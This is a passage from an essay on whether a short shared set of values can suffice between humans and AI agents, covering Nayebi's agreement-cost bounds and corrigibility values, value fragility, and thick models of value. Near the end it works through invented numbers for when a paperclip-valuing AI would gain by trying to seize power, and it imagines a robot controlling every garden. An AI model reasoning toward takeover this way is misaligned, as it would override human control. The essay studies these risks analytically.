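Even this test would not make the agents completely independent, because somebody has to decide what the learning process rewards. If two research teams both reward their agents for gathering food, it is no surprise that both groups want food. The teams would learn more from shared values they had not rewarded. For example, agents in several unrelated worlds might feed an injured stranger who could never repay them, even though doing so had left them with less food throughout their training.

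## How small a common system must be and whether a small one is enough

Researchers who compared agents from unrelated worlds would probably find fewer common values with every agent they added. A value is no longer common once a single agent rejects it, and adding more agents can't change that.

Suppose there are 100 candidate values, and each agent accepts each value with a probability of 0.9, independently of the other agents. On average, *N* agents have 100 × 0.9ᴺ values in common. In the last column of the table, all the agents instead have the same 80 values because of a common origin, and each agent accepts any of the other 20 with a probability of 0.5. In both columns, an agent accepts 90 values on average.

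| Number of agents | Common values, independent agents | Common values, agents with a common origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81 | 85 |
| 10 | 35 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 80 |

Fifty independent agents will probably have no value in common, although each accepts nearly every value on the list. Agents with a common origin soon lose most of the values they picked up separately but keep those they inherited. Adding a thousand copies of Cleo to a group would remove only the values that Cleo rejects, whereas adding a single sand-counter could remove every value on the list.

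The overlap shrinks so fast because every agent has a veto. If the support of 40 out of 50 independent agents were enough, about 99 of the 100 values would qualify, but up to ten agents might have to live by a value they reject. Agents can also bargain and agree on rules that none of them valued before, such as the boundary between A and B, so they can have many rules even if their values overlap little. But each extra rule takes time to settle, especially if the agents must compare how much it matters to each of them.

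### What agreement costs

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the computer scientist Aran Nayebi tries to work out how the effort needed to reach agreement grows. The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, each of which gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and expectations, then exchange messages and revise their estimates. They have agreed on an objective when any two of them, with high probability, expect scores that differ by no more than a small amount ε.

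For example, the objective might be a clean river. A expects a proposed dam to score 0.7 and B expects it to score 0.4. If ε is 0.05, they have to keep exchanging what they know until their estimates are at most 0.05 apart.

Nayebi proves that, in some cases, any method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of

*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Going from 10 objectives to 1,000 multiplies this by 100, and going from 2 agents to 10 multiplies it by 25. Precision is cheap by comparison, since reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 only doubles the cost. The agents in the model are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, so being cleverer would not help them. Nayebi concludes that trying to give AI systems all human values is intractable, and that people need to reach a consensus on a small list.

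However, the formula only gives a minimum, which may be low even for a long list of objectives. Ignoring the constant factor, ten agents who want to agree on 1,000 objectives to within 0.01 must exchange about 660,000 bits, less than many phones use to store one photograph. The agents may need far more, since the number of messages Nayebi proves to be enough is much larger. But the formula alone doesn't show that 1,000 objectives are too many. The communication required becomes unmanageable when the number of objectives is astronomical, for instance if the agents need a separate objective for every possible state of the world, since thirty yes-or-no facts are enough to distinguish over a billion states. Nobody knows whether human values require that many objectives or only a few thousand.

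The formula also describes the worst case. Nayebi shows that some objectives and starting beliefs require this much communication, but does not show that honesty or kindness is among them. Agents who begin with similar expectations may need to say very little. The factor *N*² reflects the number of pairs of agents, which may matter less in practice. Ten agents make 45 pairs, but nine of them could send their estimates to the tenth and get an average back, which takes 18 messages. Real agents may lie or misunderstand each other, however, and Nayebi points out that this can only make the task harder than in his model.

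A more basic problem is that the agents in the model only have to agree on estimates for objectives they are given. A and B may both come to expect the dam to score 0.55 for keeping the river clean while A still doesn't care about the river. The model doesn't describe how A could come to care, or how the group would choose its objectives. The theorem therefore gives agents who want to agree a reason to keep their list of objectives short, but it doesn't show that they would all accept a short list.

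For one natural class of methods, Nayebi finds that the worst-case effort needed to reach agreement grows not only with the number of values but also with the number of states the agents must consider, multiplied by how far apart their initial expectations are. If this initial distance is 0.1, agreeing on a single value that applies to a billion states would take roughly a thousand times as much effort as agreeing on a thousand values that each apply to a thousand states. Even a single value such as "do no harm" can therefore be hard to agree on, because it applies to almost everything anyone does.

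Agents with limited computing power face a further difficulty because they learn about each other's expectations by sampling cases. Two agents might agree about honesty in every conversation they try but disagree sharply about one rare situation, which could take an enormous number of samples to find by chance. Nayebi recommends concentrating on the situations where a mistake would be most dangerous. So a common system may need to cover a small range of situations as well as contain few values.

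### Five ranked values

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, also proposes a short list of values, for an AI assistant that is corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. In the simplest version, the assistant can carry out a plan at once, wait for a human to approve the plan or switch it off, or switch itself off. The table lists its five values in order of priority. The weights are invented, but they meet Nayebi's conditions if the task score runs from −1 to 1 and any damage the assistant might do to future options is fairly large.

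| Value | What the assistant should do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Wait for the human's decision | 10 |
| Switch access | Leave the off switch working as before | 7 |
| Truthfulness | Say only true things | 6 |
| Low impact | Avoid changing how achievable a range of other goals is | 5 |
| Task | Do the job well | 1 |

The gaps between the weights prevent the assistant from trading a higher value for a lower one. Deference scores 1 if the assistant waits and −1 if it doesn't, so the assistant loses 2 × 10 = 20 points if it acts without permission. It could gain at most 19 points by acting at once: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task. (It can't gain any for the switch, because waiting doesn't affect the switch.) If it lied, it would lose 12 points and could gain at most 7. Nayebi proves that with large enough gaps the best policy is always to wait, tell the truth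 and leave the switch alone. He argues that the usual method of training AI systems, which combines all their values into a single learned score, doesn't guarantee this.

This lean system relies on a watchful human to supply the values it leaves out. Nayebi proves that an assistant can be perfectly corrigible and still do more harm than good. For example, it may wait for Ben's approval, and Ben may approve a terrible plan. To guarantee that the assistant does no net harm on average, Nayebi also assumes that the human switches it off whenever going ahead would be worse in expectation than stopping, and that switching it off is not itself harmful on average.

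The five values also don't settle conflicts between people. Suppose Ann and Ben each have such an assistant and tell it to get the only dose of the cure. Both assistants will be honest and obedient, and will stop when their owners tell them to. But if Ann and Ben each approve their own assistant's plan, the five values don't determine which assistant should succeed. The low-impact value might make both assistants hesitate, but that wouldn't settle who should get the dose.

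It is also doubtful whether the human and the assistant share these values, because the assistant defers to the human and not the reverse. They could both accept a rule about which of them is in charge, as a captain and a sailor do. But if the assistant has no grounds of its own for accepting the rule, its deference is an imposed value, however useful it is to everyone else.

### Leaving out one value

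Some writers fear that a short list of values would be disastrous if a powerful agent cared about nothing else. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values have many components, and that losing one of them can ruin the outcome. In his best-known example, a mind that has nearly all our values but never gets bored might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feeling of discovery, but not real discoveries, could give itself the feeling. Another might make real discoveries but have no experiences, so nobody would enjoy them.

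Yudkowsky does not claim that every omission would be this bad. He once named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important items, and suggested that we might want to be friends with aliens who had evolved only these three. But he warned that human nature is too complicated for anyone to be confident in such a short list.

Competition could force an agent to keep learning without making it value variety for its own sake. Parrots and dogs suffer when they have nothing to do, whereas spiders and sea urchins seem not to mind. One explanation is that animals that depend on learning need a push to try new things. If so, competition in a changing world would repeatedly produce minds that get bored, and someone might conclude that any successful mind would. But an agent could instead look for new things only while it expects to find something better. Once it has found what it likes best,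 it may have no reason to go on looking.

### When small differences matter

Carlsmith uses the term "value fragility" for the general worry that if two agents' values differ slightly, even after both have reflected as well as they can, a future that one of them optimises very intensely will usually be worth little to the other. If this claim is false, two agents might be delighted with each other's futures without ever fully agreeing.

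The argument for value fragility is that two goals can go together over the ordinary range of options and come apart at the extremes. Suppose Ann has a robot gardener and a garden with ten plots. The robot cares only about the number of plots with flowers in them. Ann wants flowers too, but she also wants somewhere to sit, and her score is the number of flower plots multiplied by the number of empty ones. The last two columns show what happens if the robot also gives some weight to Ann's score. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

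| Flower plots | Robot's score | Ann's score | Robot's score plus 0.1 × Ann's | Robot's score plus 0.5 × Ann's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 24 | 8.4 | 18 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 9.6 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Ann and the robot agree about every new plot until half the garden is in flower. She may never discover that their values differ if the robot has only enough seeds for five plots. With unlimited seeds, it will plant all ten and leave her with nothing she wants.

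Carlsmith thinks that similar values generally lead to such different outcomes only under extreme optimisation, though he leaves open how much is needed. Very different values do so immediately, since even a half-hearted effort to make paperclips produces hardly anything that people care about. It is also uncertain whether powerful agents will optimise so hard. An agent might get 99% of what it wants from a small amount of resources, care only about the next few years, or have rules about how to act as well as goals. Whether a short list of common values is enough may therefore depend on what else the agents value and how strongly they pursue it.

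Some values are hardly fragile. Someone who wants at least one paperclip to exist will be happy with a universe full of them, although an agent that wants as many as possible will not be happy with just one. Carlsmith points out that people who care mainly about preventing suffering can accept a universe of paperclips or rocks, because rocks don't suffer. So a common system consisting only of the value "that suffering end" could be entirely stable and still not be enough for us, because its holders may be satisfied with a future that most people would find empty.

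Another remedy is what Carlsmith calls niceness, in which one agent gives some weight to how things go by the other's standards. In the last column, where the robot adds half of Ann's score to its own, it does best with six flower plots, and Ann gets 24 out of a possible 25. Niceness adds only one item to the robot's values but covers everything Ann cares about, because it refers to her values instead of listing them. Nayebi's deference is similar, since the assistant doesn't need a list of the human's values to wait for her decision.

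However, a little niceness may not change anything. If the robot adds only a tenth of Ann's score to its own, it still does best by planting the whole garden. Carlsmith observes that he might want to be nice to every ant but never act on it, because he has too many other priorities. The robot must also understand what Ann wants, and the weight it gives her means little unless their scores can be put on the same scale. And if Ann's own goals needed vast resources, even a fairly generous robot might leave her far short of them.

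### One powerful agent or many

Many people worry less about value fragility when power is divided among many agents, but Carlsmith is not sure why this should help. If he has no power himself, and the universe is divided among one agent that wants paperclips, another that wants staples and a third that wants thumbtacks, he is no better off than if it were all paperclips. Adding agents makes it more likely that one of them will share his values, but perhaps not by much if only an exact match is enough.

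Two comments on Carlsmith's essay suggest reasons for hope. Owen Cotton-Barratt notes that agents who have to live together are under pressure to be considerate, because each rewards consideration in the others. One of them may also notice what the rest have overlooked, whereas nobody can correct a single ruler whose idea of the good is slightly wrong. Matthew Barnett gives the example of a completely selfish man, who can usually keep his house and live as he likes even though the rest of the world doesn't share his goals and is billions of times more powerful.

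Barnett's example is encouraging, but it depends on laws and on other people's moral attitudes. If the man's neighbours were the sand-counter and the pi machine, they might leave him alone only while removing him would take more resources than they would gain from his house. Even so, the example shows that an agent can do fairly well among others who don't share its values, as long as it has a space of its own.

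Carlsmith also points out that value fragility affects both sides. An AI system that wants paperclips may see as little value in a future run by humans as humans see in a future full of paperclips, which gives it a reason to seize power. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a system would get 10 units of value from a human-run future, 100 from taking over, and 0 from trying and failing. It would do better on average by trying even if its chance of success were only one in five. If the human-run future were worth 99 to it, it would do better by trying only if its chance of success were above 99%. Carlsmith suggests making credible commitments to share power, so that such systems would find the alternative to taking over acceptable.

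A small common value system, like a short and clear treaty, can still fail because it leaves one party with almost nothing it wants. But even a share worth 99 would not stop an agent that was certain to win without losses, just as a treaty could not hold back A if A could conquer the south without losses.

### Short principles in new situations

Even agents who sincerely accept a short list of values may not know how to apply it. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) imagine a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. The system has been instructed to be helpful. It could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain the ideas and leave her to answer the questions, and all three could be called helpful. Adding "but be safe" might lead the system to refuse to give any medical advice, and it is hard to predict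 how a further principle would interact with the others.

Lists of preferences have a similar weakness, because different reasons can lead to the same choices, as with the woman who always picked family doctors. Someone who puts her career before her friends may be ambitious, or she may be giving in to pressure from her family.

Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick" models of value, which represent what a value is for, how it relates to other values and when it applies. Walzer uses "thick" differently, to describe the full moral code of a culture. Suppose honesty and tact conflict when a friend asks what you think of his novel. A further value, respect for the other person, may explain why you should tell him the ending is weak but not read out his worst sentences in front of other people. Someone who understands that reason can also apply it to a painting or a business plan.

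"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" describes a method in which a language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If the interviewer asked only for a preference or a principle, many people would probably reply "pro-life" or "pro-choice". The interviewer instead asks what they would pay attention to in choosing their words, and they may mention kindness or support. People on opposite sides of the abortion debate can agree on such answers. This agreement may help a chatbot talk to the girl, but it doesn't settle whether abortion should be legal.

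Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. They think a model can likewise limit what counts as a value without imposing a particular view of how to live. This is a reasonable aim, but a format for values is less neutral than a grammar. One version would exclude "acquiring wealth" because people want wealth only as a means to something else, but a miser could want it for its own sake. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Joe Edelman proposes testing a format by checking that it can express familiar values and can't express things that aren't values. But somebody has to choose the examples, and we may not know what a familiar value would be for agents very unlike us. *Full-Stack Alignment* also acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

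Their criticism is compatible with a common system that has only a few values, since the system can describe each one in detail. The law of theft, for example, rests on one short prohibition, but judges have been deciding for centuries whether it covers borrowing a horse without permission or keeping a coin found in the street. In Nayebi's terms, such a system has few objectives but applies to many states, so agreeing on it may still take a lot of effort. Adding detail also gives the agents more chances to discover that they meant different things.

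### Rules for relations only

A defender of lean systems can reply that the common rules don't have to guide anyone's whole life. They only have to govern how agents treat each other, and each agent can use its own fuller values for everything else. Edelman draws a similar distinction in the interview. People generally feel that everyone has to follow the same norms, such as driving on the same side of the road, whereas what makes a life meaningful can vary from person to person. (He would also welcome learning a wiser value from someone else, which is different from having to adopt it.)

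This is a good reply to much of what Yudkowsky says. If the mind without boredom replays its favourite experience in its own home, its neighbours may think it is wasting its life, but they can still write novels and climb mountains. The common rules don't need to mention boredom or the many other things that make Ann's life worth living, provided that they leave her enough room and resources to pursue them. Hart's list is short for much the same reason, since he was asking only what people need in order to live together.

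But relations between agents also produce hard cases. Suppose A and B have agreed never to enter each other's region without permission. Rain then washes manure from A's pasture down the river and into the coastal waters where B fishes. A has not entered B's region and doesn't see how it has broken the rule. B replies that A's manure crossed the boundary and killed the fish. If the rule covered everything that crosses a boundary, A would need B's permission to light a fire on a windy day, but if it covered only agents, B could flood A's pasture by building a dam.

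The rule does not settle this case, but A and B can settle it without agreeing about everything else. They might revise their bargain, since A could fence off the river cheaply and B might offer fish in return. They might also agree in advance to accept an arbitrator's decision, as Bok's inclusion of fair procedures suggests. A short list of values with one good procedure can deal with cases that nobody foresaw. However, the arbitrator must draw on values that aren't on the list, and A may reject her if A suspects that she favors fishing.

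So lean rules can guide agents in the cases they plainly cover, and in others if the agents trust the procedure. They guide agents poorly when only one party recognises something as a harm. A might agree to pay for dead fish, because it can see that B loses its catch, but it may be baffled if B demands compensation because the sheep bells disturb the spirits of B's ancestors.

### When one agent shapes everyone's future

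The reply that each agent can keep its own values depends on the agents having separate lives. It fails if one agent controls the conditions under which all the others live. Suppose Ann's robot takes over every garden in the country. It never lies or steals, and the owners have all signed a contract that lets it plant as it sees fit, so it keeps every rule on a short list. The robot's values beyond that list now almost entirely determine what happens to the gardens. Its lack of interest in benches hardly mattered when it had only a few seeds, but now it leaves everybody without a place to sit.

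Agents may also be unable to separate because they depend on something they can't divide, such as the atmosphere. A might want a cold climate for its sheep's wool while B wants a warm one for its fish. They may agree on a temperature both can tolerate, or one may pay the other to accept its preference. But if one agent can set the temperature by itself, telling it to stay in its own region won't protect the other.

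Decisions about which minds to create are even harder, as they were for Gloor's minimal morality, because rules for how agents treat each other are not enough to settle which agents there will be. A company that designs the AI systems that will do most of the world's work, for example, could respect every existing person's property and still determine what a large part of the future population values.

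An assistant that advises millions of people raises a milder version of the problem. If it keeps nudging its users towards the same ideas of health or success, they may gradually lose the different values that the rules were supposed to leave them free to pursue, even if it never forces anyone to do anything. Edelman worries in the interview that AI systems could spread their makers' values, or draw people towards whatever values are most popular. He wants an assistant that helps users reason better without supplying the conclusions. This requires considerably more than not lying, because an assistant can change what people care about by telling them only true things.

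In such cases, the agents could add to the common system until it covered whatever the powerful agent was likely to affect, but they would then have to agree on a great deal and might still forget the benches. They could instead make the powerful agent care about each person's own values, though it would then have to weigh Ann's wishes against Ben's. Or they could make sure it lets people overrule it, as Nayebi's assistant does, which would leave people to settle their own disagreements. A rule that no agent may gain so much power would be much shorter, but the others would have to adopt it while they were still strong enough to enforce it.
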